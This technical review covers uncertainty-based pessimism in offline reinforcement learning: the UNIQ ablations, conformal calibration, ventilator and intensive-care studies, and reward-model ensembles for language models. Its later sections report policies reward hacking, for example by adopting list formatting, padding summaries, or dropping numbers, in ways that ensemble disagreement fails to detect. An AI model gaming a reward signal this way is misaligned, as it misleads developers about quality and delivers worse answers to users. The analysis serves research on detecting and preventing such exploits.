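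### Scores and ablations

On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds, compared with a published 81.6 for IQL. UNIQ scored higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. The average gain was 4.3 points on medium-replay data and 4.4 on medium data (own calculation), although Upadhyay singles out the replay data as the method's clearest strength. EDAC averaged 92.9 but used far more computation.

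The ablations cover four datasets with one seed. The table combines the relevant rows. "Rescaled" means UNIQ divides disagreement by $\hat q$.

| | Halfcheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, $\kappa$ set per task | 45.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.4 |
| Not rescaled, $\kappa=1$ | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 45.2 |
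| Rescaled, $\kappa=1$ | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| Rescaled, $\kappa=0.5$ | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| Rescaled, $\kappa=0$ | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Rescaled, $\kappa=0$, second run | 45.5 | 44.8 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 56.1 |
| One head per expectile | 45.0 | 59.1 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 59.1 |

The main text compares the first two rows, but the appendix shows that these runs differ in pessimism setting as well as rescaling. On hopper's medium-replay data, the rescaled run scored 59.3 with $\kappa=0$, and the unscaled run scored 16.1 with $\kappa=1$. Upadhyay concludes that the rescaling is critical, but the rescaled method scored only 13.7 at $\kappa=1$. The collapse therefore came from $\kappa$, which multiplies the raw disagreement in both versions. In the appendix, Upadhyay acknowledges that both versions collapse at $\kappa=1$ and says that rescaling helps at 0.5,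 but the tables there contain no unscaled run at that setting.

At $\kappa=1$, rescaling raises the four-task average from 45.2 to 48.0, through gains of 7.2 points on hopper's medium data and 5.1 on walker2d's. But the two runs with $\kappa=0$ differ by 7.8 points on walker2d despite having the same seed and listed settings, so a gain of this size on a single seed can't be distinguished from noise.

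The sweep over $\kappa$ supports the narrower conclusion that no single setting suited all four tasks. Setting $\kappa=1$ gave the best result on hopper's medium data but a disastrous one on its replay data, as one would expect from a term with an uncalibrated scale. The advantage of choosing $\kappa$ for each task is also uncertain. According to the caption, the full method used $\kappa=0.5$ on the three medium datasets, but its scores there are identical to those at $\kappa=1$. With the scores from the 0.5 row, the full method's average would be 57.5, about the same as with $\kappa=0$ on every task (own calculation).

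The last row is the most problematic for the method. With one head per expectile there is no disagreement, so $u$ is zero everywhere, $\tau(s)$ is constant and $\kappa$ has no effect. This version has no uncertainty estimate, yet it averaged 59.1, against 59.4 for the full method. Upadhyay calls the result an artefact of the tasks and of $\kappa=1$, which penalises the larger ensembles. But the runs at $\kappa=0$, which avoid that penalty and keep the adaptive expectile, still average only 56.1 and 57.7.

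It is also unclear how the ablations relate to the main results. On hopper's medium-replay data, the full method scores 101.6 in the main table but 59.3 in the ablation. If the ablation run were one of the three seeds in the main average, the other two would have to average 122.8, higher than any score in the table (own calculation). The ablation runs may have been shorter, since the learning curve for this dataset stays low for the first 700,000 of a million steps. Every ablation average is below 73.5, the average of IQL's published scores on the same four datasets. The ablations therefore provide little evidence about why the full method beat IQL.

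### What the threshold covers

The conformal guarantee is that a new transition from the same source has a Bellman residual below $\hat q$ with probability at least 90%. The expectile, however, depends on whether the disagreement between the heads exceeds $\hat q$. An appendix proposition claims that $u$ exceeds 1 in at most 10% of familiar states, but this does not follow from the guarantee, which does not bound disagreement. Suppose the three heads predict 5 below their mean, exactly the mean, and 5 above it, and that the mean fits every transition to within 1. Then $\hat q$ is at most 1 and the disagreement is 4.1, so $u$ is above 4 in every state (own example).

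Underestimating disagreement is more dangerous than overestimating it. If a state's disagreement $u$ should be 2 and $\hat q$ is 1, the expectile should be 0.50. If the heads disagree only a fifth as much as they should, $u$ falls to 0.4 and the expectile rises to 0.88, close to its most optimistic value (own calculation). Dividing disagreement by a quantile of the residuals carries this shortfall into the expectile, whereas dividing errors by disagreement, as in the multiplier of 8.2, would have revealed it on held-out data.

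A Bellman residual is also a poor measure of how wrong a value is. If the heads overestimate every state's value by 100, the errors at the current and next states nearly cancel, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the residual changes by only 1. Random rewards produce large residuals even when the values are correct (own derivation). Both noise and poor fit raise $\hat q$, which lowers $u$ and makes UNIQ less cautious.

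Early in training, when the heads fit badly, $\hat q$ is large and most states get an expectile near the maximum. Bai and colleagues instead started with a strong penalty on untried actions, because early uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, and relaxed it as training went on. In their tests, this schedule worked better across tasks than a constant weight.

Even a guarantee about the right quantity would hold only on average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out transitions are routine, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 50 are rare, with errors around 10. The 90% threshold is about 0.95, and the guarantee holds even though every rare transition exceeds it (own example). An average guarantee is enough to choose one risk threshold that limits the overall rate of unsafe decisions, as *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*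 (2025) does with conformal calibration, but it is not enough for a per-state weight.

No method can give a useful guarantee for each state without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, any procedure with guaranteed coverage at every input must produce intervals of infinite expected length. The true function might have a spike at any given input, and a finite dataset would almost certainly miss it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) notes that methods can approach coverage at each input as data grow, if the distribution is smooth enough. Rare states have the least data, so they benefit least from such smoothness.

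Out-of-distribution inputs violate the exchangeability assumption. The held-out transitions come from the behaviour policy, but the learned policy may visit other states. UNIQ also splits the data by transition, so the steps just before and after a held-out one are usually in the training set. This probably makes the residuals smaller than they would be on a new episode. Holding out whole episodes would avoid this but leave far fewer independent examples (own inference).

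The remaining effect of dividing $\sigma$ by $\hat q$ is a change of units. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, $\sigma$ and $\hat q$ both grow tenfold and $u$ stays the same, so one set of sigmoid settings can be used for tasks with different reward scales. Because the divisor is the same for every state, it doesn't change how states are ranked, and it cannot correct an estimate whose shortfall varies, like the one in Singh's test.

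### Calibrating by group, or for a new policy

One fix, which UNIQ does not use, is to sort states into groups in advance and compute a separate threshold for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds within every group. At 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine held-out records, and with fewer its threshold is infinite (own calculation). An infinite threshold is a sensible default for a penalty, since a group without data would get the maximum weight. Coverage within a group is still only an average, so the approach relies on the states in a group having similar errors.

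Weighted conformal prediction addresses the change of policy by weighting each held-out error by how much more common its input is under the new distribution than under the old one. It also gives the new input a weight and treats its error as infinite. With 999 held-out errors of weight 1 and 90% coverage, the threshold becomes infinite once the new input's weight exceeds 111 (own calculation). The method therefore suits a cautious penalty because it stops giving finite bounds where data are too sparse.

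The theorem requires the ratio between the two distributions to be known and finite. The ratio is infinite for an action the behaviour policy never took, and for rare actions it must be estimated from the same few records that made the value uncertain. Researchers have developed this approach for offline data, but for evaluating a finished policy. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) learns ratios for whole trajectories to bound a policy's return from its initial state. If the new policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each of ten recorded actions, the ratio for the trajectory is 2^10 = 1,024.

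*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) warns that the direct version loses coverage when the model behind the ratios is wrong. Its alternative draws a substitute action for each held-out record and keeps the record only if the substitute matches the recorded action. An untried action never matches, so this method gives no information about it either. Neither paper uses its intervals to set a penalty during training.

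Online conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), needs no ratio. A version in the textbook adjusts the threshold after every prediction:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \delta),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = \delta = 0.1$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and a success lowers it by 0.01. For errors between 0 and 1, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions is then within 1.1 percentage points of 10%, whatever the data (own calculation from the published bound). But the method has to observe the outcome of each prediction, and in offline learning nobody observes the outcome of an untried action.

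Upadhyay suggests online updates as future work, to reduce the lag in $\hat q$ while the value heads are still changing. Held-out transitions could supply the outcomes for these updates. The threshold would follow the heads more closely but would still reflect only recorded behaviour (own inference).

### Random priors and a minimum penalty

Other repairs try to improve the disagreement itself. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) argues that ensembles trained on resampled data have no source of uncertainty beyond the data. It adds a fixed random network, called a prior, to each ensemble member. Training cancels out the random part on recorded actions but not on other actions, so the members keep disagreeing about those. Priors do not replace independent targets, which *VIPeR* (2023) also adopts to avoid the flaw in shared targets.

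Bai and colleagues tested random priors in offline learning on 15 locomotion datasets with five seeds. Priors raised their method's average score from 74.4 to 76.7 and lowered the average standard deviation across seeds from 5.3 to 2.4. The gain in score is just under two standard errors, so it is suggestive (own calculation). Bai and colleagues measured how uncertainty rises as actions move away from the data, but not whether it matches the size of the critics' errors. Far from the data, the critics' disagreement depends on the chosen scale of the random networks. Priors can therefore improve the ranking of actions by uncertainty and still leave the scale of the uncertainty wrong (own inference).

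Estimates may not match the true dynamics in poorly covered regions, so *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic, to be fine-tuned online. This suits systems that can keep learning after deployment, but a purely offline user would still have to pick one policy without trying it.

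Setting a minimum penalty in every state does not require a better uncertainty estimate. If the minimum equals plain CQL's weight, a state whose uncertainty the method underestimates gets the same treatment as under plain CQL, and the estimate can only add caution (own inference). However, the minimum would over-penalize well-covered states, which need less weight than sparse ones under Kumar and colleagues' lower bound. It would also rule out the relaxed penalties that probably produced most of the gain in Luo and colleagues' method.

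The closest thing to a test is the optional CQL-style term that Ghasemipour and colleagues combined with critic disagreement in MSG. The term's best weight varied between datasets, so a minimum also has to be chosen for each dataset. They found the best weights by running the policies in the environment.

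## Studies on hospital records and language models

Researchers can test a D4RL policy in its simulator, but they cannot test policies this way on ventilated patients, so hospital studies either estimate a policy's return from recorded treatment or build a simulator of the patients. Yu and colleagues did both for T-CQL, and the two evaluations gave conflicting results for ordinary CQL. Developers of language models have a related problem, because the reward used to train the policy is itself a learned prediction.

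### Ventilator settings from 11,585 patients

The data come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of intensive-care records. Yu and colleagues selected 11,585 adults on pressure-controlled ventilation, with 994,080 hours of treatment in total, and kept 20% of the data for testing. Every two hours the policy chooses five settings: the inspiratory pressure, the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP), the oxygen fraction, the breathing rate, and the ratio of time breathing in to time breathing out. Each setting has five to eight levels, giving 13,440 possible actions. The records average 37 steps per action (own calculation), spread over patients in very different conditions, so in any one state most actions are OOD.

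The reward is +1 at the end of an episode if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 otherwise. Yu and colleagues consider mortality alone a poor measure of ventilation, because it misses early lung injury in patients who survive. They therefore add a reward at each earlier step:

$$r_t = 0.5\,\frac{\text{APACHE}_t - \text{APACHE}_{t+1}}{\text{APACHE}_{\max}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{DP}_t - \text{DP}_{t+1}}{\text{DP}_{\max}}.$$

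APACHE is the APACHE-II score, a standard measure of how ill a patient is. DP is the driving pressure, roughly the peak pressure minus PEEP, and high values can injure the lungs. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last readings, so a dangerous peak in between doesn't lower the total if it passes before the last reading (own derivation). A policy can also earn part of the reward directly by turning down a pressure that it controls.

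### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the return of a finished policy $\pi$ from recorded transitions. It trains a new critic by repeating the update

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q\; \mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2\Big].$$

The target in this update uses the action $\pi$ would take next, instead of the maximum over actions in the first section's Bellman update. Once the critic converges, the average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the test states is the estimated return.

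Fitted Q-evaluation still relies on the critic's values for actions that may not be in the records. In the three-state example, the faulty policy goes on from state 2 and then jumps. If the new critic also assigns jumping a value of 9, fitted Q-evaluation gives the policy a value of 8.1 in state 2, although its true value there is 0.9 (own calculation). A critic trained on the same records with a similar network may well repeat the mistake that produced the policy. The estimate for the clinicians is much less affected, since the records contain their actions.

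Yu and colleagues compared T-CQL with DeepVent, an earlier ventilation method based on CQL; Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ), which considers only actions that the behaviour policy was reasonably likely to take; and DDQN, a standard online method with no conservative penalty. DDQN's Q-values rose well above 1 on out-of-distribution cases, so Yu and colleagues left DDQN out of the estimates from records. They chose 1 as the limit because it is the highest return without the intermediate rewards. With those rewards, the limit is closer to 2 (own derivation). T-CQL, DeepVent and BCQ all stayed below 1, so this test does not distinguish an adaptive weight from a fixed one.

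### Ninety-eight simulated patients

For the second evaluation, Yu and colleagues ran each policy on 98 "digital twins". These are settings of a detailed model of the heart and lungs, with starting conditions drawn from ranges calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital. The simulator computes how the patient responds to each choice, so a policy's earlier actions affect the conditions it must handle later. A policy complied with the safety constraints if it kept blood oxygen at 60 mmHg or above, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or below, and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH₂O or below.

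| | Estimated return, records | Estimated mortality score, records | Safety compliance, simulation | As patients out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 0.27 | 43.88% | 43 |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 0.24 | 41.83% | 41 |
| DeepVent (CQL) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 34.69% | 34 |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 0.16 | 47.96% | 47 |
| DDQN | left out | left out | 22.45% | 22 |

The last column was calculated for this report. Yu and colleagues describe the rate as the proportion of times that a policy met all the constraints, but every rate matches a whole number of patients out of 98. By that count, T-CQL leads the clinicians by four patients. Even if T-CQL had succeeded with four patients for whom the clinicians' choices failed, and never the reverse, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125 (also calculated for this report). The clinicians also never treated these simulated patients, so their score depends on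 how well their recorded choices transfer to the simulation.

CQL scored 0.79 on the records, compared with 0.46 for the clinicians, but in simulation it did worse than them by nine patients. Leaving out T-CQL and DDQN, the two evaluations rank the remaining three policies in opposite orders.

Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluation on static records is unreliable, and the weakness of fitted Q-evaluation described above would produce this pattern. But the two evaluations also measure different things. The reward favours lower driving pressure, while the simulation requires adequate gas exchange, and gentler ventilation can leave a patient with too little oxygen or too much carbon dioxide. The simulation's other outcome fits this explanation. CQL reduced driving pressure in 33 patients, one fewer than met the safety constraints, so its failures were probably not due to driving pressure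 (own inference). The simulated patients were also based on a different hospital from the training data. The study cannot separate these causes, but an estimated return on records is not enough to establish that a ventilation policy is safe.

T-CQL did best in both evaluations, but its lead over CQL on the records is uncertain. The difference was 0.08, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.13 over five runs, which makes it only about 1.3 standard errors (own calculation). In simulation the lead was 13 patients.

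These results don't show that the adaptive weight helped, because the encoder and consistency term changed with it, the reward is new, and no ablation changes only the weight. A larger fixed weight might have done as well (own inference). T-CQL's average penalty is at least as strong as that of plain CQL with the same $\alpha_0$, and its settings were the closest to the clinicians' of all the learned policies, as expected from a stronger penalty. A fair comparison would give CQL the same encoder and a fixed weight equal to T-CQL's average.

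Yu and colleagues also never compare $u$ with the critic's actual error, although their simulator would let them. One could run the policy from many simulated states, record the returns, and check whether the critic's predictions are less accurate where $u$ is high (own proposal). The training loss pushes $u$ towards zero, so one would first want to check whether $u$ still varies at all.

### Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded

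T-CQL's state leaves out the current ventilator settings because the policy controls them. But clinicians adjust a ventilator from its current settings, and the reward for lower driving pressure also depends on those settings. This makes them what statisticians call a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both the recorded action and the reward but is missing from the critic's input (own application to T-CQL).

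*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) uses an uncertainty estimate to deal with this problem. A small example with invented numbers shows why ordinary ensembles miss it. Half the patients in a large dataset received drug A, and 80% of them recovered. The other half received drug B, and 40% of them recovered. Two possible worlds fit these records equally well. In world 1, doctors chose at random and A is better. In world 2, doctors gave A to robust patients and B to frail ones, but nobody recorded frailty. Only 10% of the frail patients would have recovered on A, and all the robust ones would have recovered on B.

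| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery if everyone gets A | 80% | 45% |
| Recovery if everyone gets B | 40% | 70% |

With enough records, every member of an ordinary ensemble will learn that A goes with 80% recovery and B with 40%. The members will agree almost perfectly, even if their starting weights differ widely, because the data contain those rates. More records of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty, so it is not epistemic in the sense used here, and it is not randomness in the environment either.

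Pace and colleagues call it delphic uncertainty. They split the variance of a predicted value into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_w[\text{noise within world } w]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_w[\text{model disagreement within world } w]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\bar Q_w)}_{\text{delphic}}.$$

Here $w$ ranges over the worlds that could have produced the records, and $\bar Q_w$ is the average prediction in world $w$. For drug A, the average predictions in the two worlds are 0.80 and 0.45, so the last term stays at 0.03 no matter how large the dataset gets (own calculation).

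To estimate that term, they train several world models. Each one infers a hidden variable $z$ from a patient's whole trajectory, then uses it to predict both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The models differ in the number of hidden dimensions and in the assumed distribution of $z$. Each model then reweights the recorded outcomes to estimate a new policy's return, and the variance of these estimates across models is the uncertainty estimate $u_d(s,a)$. The method subtracts $\lambda u_d(s,a)$ from CQL's Bellman target and keeps CQL's fixed penalty, which covers actions with little data. The new penalty covers actions whose results may be misleading.

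A finite set of world models cannot include every possible explanation, and the size of $u_d$ depends on which models the developer chose to train. Pace and colleagues say that better ways of choosing the models would probably improve calibration. They tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that scored best under fitted Q-evaluation on validation data.

### Sepsis and intensive care

Pace and colleagues' first test used a simulator of patients with sepsis. One patient in five has diabetes, which the behaviour policy uses to choose treatments but the dataset omits. The policy combines three treatments: antibiotics, ventilation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They changed one property of the data at a time and tracked all three uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty fell the most with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty rose the most with noisier rewards. Delphic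 uncertainty rose the most when the behaviour policy depended more strongly on diabetes. Extra data did not reduce delphic uncertainty, which was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depends on diabetes in this simulator. Most methods have weaker evidence that their estimates respond to the right cause, although this test does not check whether the estimates are the right size.

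In the simulator, the policy had a higher return than CQL, BCQ and plain imitation, especially when the confounding was strong. Across ten runs, CQL's performance fell more than imitation's as the hidden variable's influence grew.

The second test used more than 33,000 intensive-care stays at Bern University Hospital. Each hour, the policy decides whether to give fluids and whether to give vasopressors, so it has four actions. Pace and colleagues hid up to 14 variables, such as age, weight and diagnoses, during training and restored them for the evaluation. They measured the strength of confounding by a ratio $\Gamma$, which compares how often doctors choose a treatment for different values of the hidden variable. If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden variable has no influence on that choice. Scores run from 0 to 100.

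| Hidden variables | $\Gamma$ | Imitation | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Hiding all 14 variables lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points, and the new penalty recovered 2.9 of them. Across all 16 comparisons, the penalty's average gain over CQL was 3.3 points where $\Gamma$ was above 10 and 0.2 points where it was lower (own calculation). This dependence on $\Gamma$ is more persuasive than any single score, because there is no obvious reason why a generally stronger penalty would produce it.

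These scores are still estimates from records. Pace and colleagues use a doubly robust method, which starts from fitted Q-evaluation and corrects its estimate using recorded outcomes wherever the new policy might have made the same choice as the doctor. This method works much better with four actions than it would with T-CQL's 13,440, where such matches are rare (own inference).

They also asked six clinicians to compare treatments for 45 patients without knowing which method had proposed them. In each comparison, one treatment came from imitation and the other from CQL or the delphic method. The clinicians preferred the delphic method's choices when much of the patient's background was hidden, and preferred imitation when they could see more of it. However, the patients were synthetic, with each variable sampled separately, so some may have had combinations of readings that no real patient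 would have.

Later work has mostly looked for bounds or guarantees instead of estimating this uncertainty. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume the worst about every record in which the behaviour policy chose differently. For each action they compute

$$\underline Q(s,a) = P(a|s)\Big(\tilde r + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'} \underline Q(s',a')\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a|s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\Big),$$

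where $P(a|s)$ is how often the behaviour policy chose the action, $\tilde r$ the average recorded reward and $r_{\min}$ the lowest possible reward. In the drug example, with recovery worth 1, the bound is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. Both bounds hold in both worlds, with no uncertainty estimate that could be too small. But the policy then chooses A, which is the worse drug in world 2 (own calculation). The bound also favours common actions, much as a large CQL weight does.

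Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the agent. In Pong, the expert demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so an agent that cannot see the opponent learns that central shots are good in general. Their method beat a standard deep Q-network in all twelve games, but it drew new demonstrations from the expert during training rather than using a fixed dataset. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) develops algorithms with guarantees for fixed datasets with hidden confounders, including algorithms for imitation learning.

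### Reward models that make the same mistakes

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction when they are predicting the reward. To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The language model is the policy, and it learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As it changes, it produces answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model may score these new answers incorrectly. Reward hacking means exploiting such errors to get a high score for a poor answer.

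The usual safeguard penalizes the policy more the further it moves from its starting point, with the same weight for all prompts. Like CQL's fixed weight, this weight does not depend on how reliable the predictions are for a particular input. An ensemble of reward models allows a separate penalty for each response, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean.

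Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models scored new text very differently. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

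Using ensembles of five reward models helped. In one comparison on the Reddit task, the policy generated several summaries, the reward model chose one, and a larger reward model judged whether it was better than the starting policy's output. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. This resembles Singh's finding that robot predictors with a shared part were less well calibrated than separate ones.

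The penalty on disagreement contributed little to this gain. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the ways of combining scores, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better for smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out individual errors, which does not require an uncertainty estimate (own inference).

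Reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble gave higher rewards to the changed outputs, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them.

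Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. As a simple example (own derivation), suppose each reward model's error is $b + e_k$, where $b$ is shared and the $e_k$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $K$ models shrinks the independent part to $\sigma/\sqrt K$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, and disagreement between the models measures only $\sigma$. With $b = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean reward still leaves the answer overrated by 1.5 on average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the average reward model, including any bias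 its members share.

The results also depended on the choice of judge, as they did for the ventilator policies. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking, with quality falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Shrinking the reward

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with uncertainty:

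$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda U}, \qquad U = 0.5\,\sigma_m + 0.5\,\sigma_h.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five critics and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among human annotators about the reward. Singha prefers the reciprocal to the exponential $e^{-\lambda U}$, which suppresses uncertain rewards so strongly that little learning signal remains. The reciprocal is also less sensitive to errors in the scale of $U$. With $\lambda = 2$ and a correct $U$ of 3, the reciprocal leaves 14% of the reward and the exponential 0.25%. If $U$ is underestimated by half, these rise to 25% and 5%, so the reciprocal changes by a factor of 1.75 and the exponential by a factor of 20 (own calculation). The argument is based on the shapes of the curves, and the component ablation does not include an exponential version.

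When choosing actions, the method applies the same factor to the predicted value. This is a problem for negative values, because shrinking them raises their score. An action worth −4 with $U = 1$ gets a score of −1.3 and so beats an action worth −2 with no uncertainty (own calculation). Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

Although learning from human feedback motivates the method, Singha tested it on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The grids contain traps that give 4 points on every visit but count against the true objective, and a goal worth 10 points. Over the last 100 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, a standard deep Q-network visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, CQL 4,366.6 times and the new method 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard network. CQL's failure is unsurprising, since its penalty applies to unfamiliar actions and these agents had plenty of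 experience with the traps (own inference).

An ablation on a smaller grid separates the two sources of uncertainty. The baseline visited the trap 16.2 times, and estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting by critic disagreement alone reduced it to 4, by annotator disagreement alone to 9, and by both to about 0. Singha argues that annotators can still disagree about a trap after the critics agree on it, which is an advantage of a signal from outside the ensemble.

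However, the test makes that signal unrealistically good. One of the simulated annotators has a noise level of 1.0 in trap states and 0.2 everywhere else, so the uncertainty estimate marks the traps by design. With real annotators, a trap that fools everyone would produce no disagreement. Avoiding traps also did not guarantee completing the task. On the smaller grid, the method's true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets if it wanders for the maximum of 40 steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal (own calculation).

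### Conservative first, online later

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ask whether conservative offline training protects a language model that later continues to learn from a reward model. They trained Qwen3-14B with Direct Preference Optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used three values (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379) of the coefficient $\beta$, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and measured true performance by whether the answers were correct.

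Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by how far the learned reward rises above the true one, after dividing each by its starting value. They add up this gap over the periods when it is positive. The total was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. The researchers conclude that more conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse.

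The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The same $\beta$ also sets the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment changes both stages at once (own observation). The damage measure also has a problem. The gap was usually negative, and for the lowest $\beta$ it fell to −3 million. This could happen if the first evaluation found no correct answers, because the divisor would then be a rounding constant of about $10^{-7}$, and a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to produce the number (own calculation). Every correct answer would then push the gap far below zero, where it does not count as damage, so the least conservative policy would look safer than it was.

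The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of the policy's answers, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the measured randomness of the answers was almost identical for all three policies, and the most conservative policy's answers were slightly closer to the training data. The derivation in their appendix also shows randomness increasing as $\beta$ rises, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove.

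The study did not use disagreement among the reward models in training, so it does not test an uncertainty-weighted penalty. Sahoo and colleagues propose, as future work, lowering $\beta$ as disagreement grows, which is the reverse of T-CQL's rule. This looser rule may work for a policy that can still collect new answers and have them checked, but a ventilator policy trained only on old records cannot correct itself that way.
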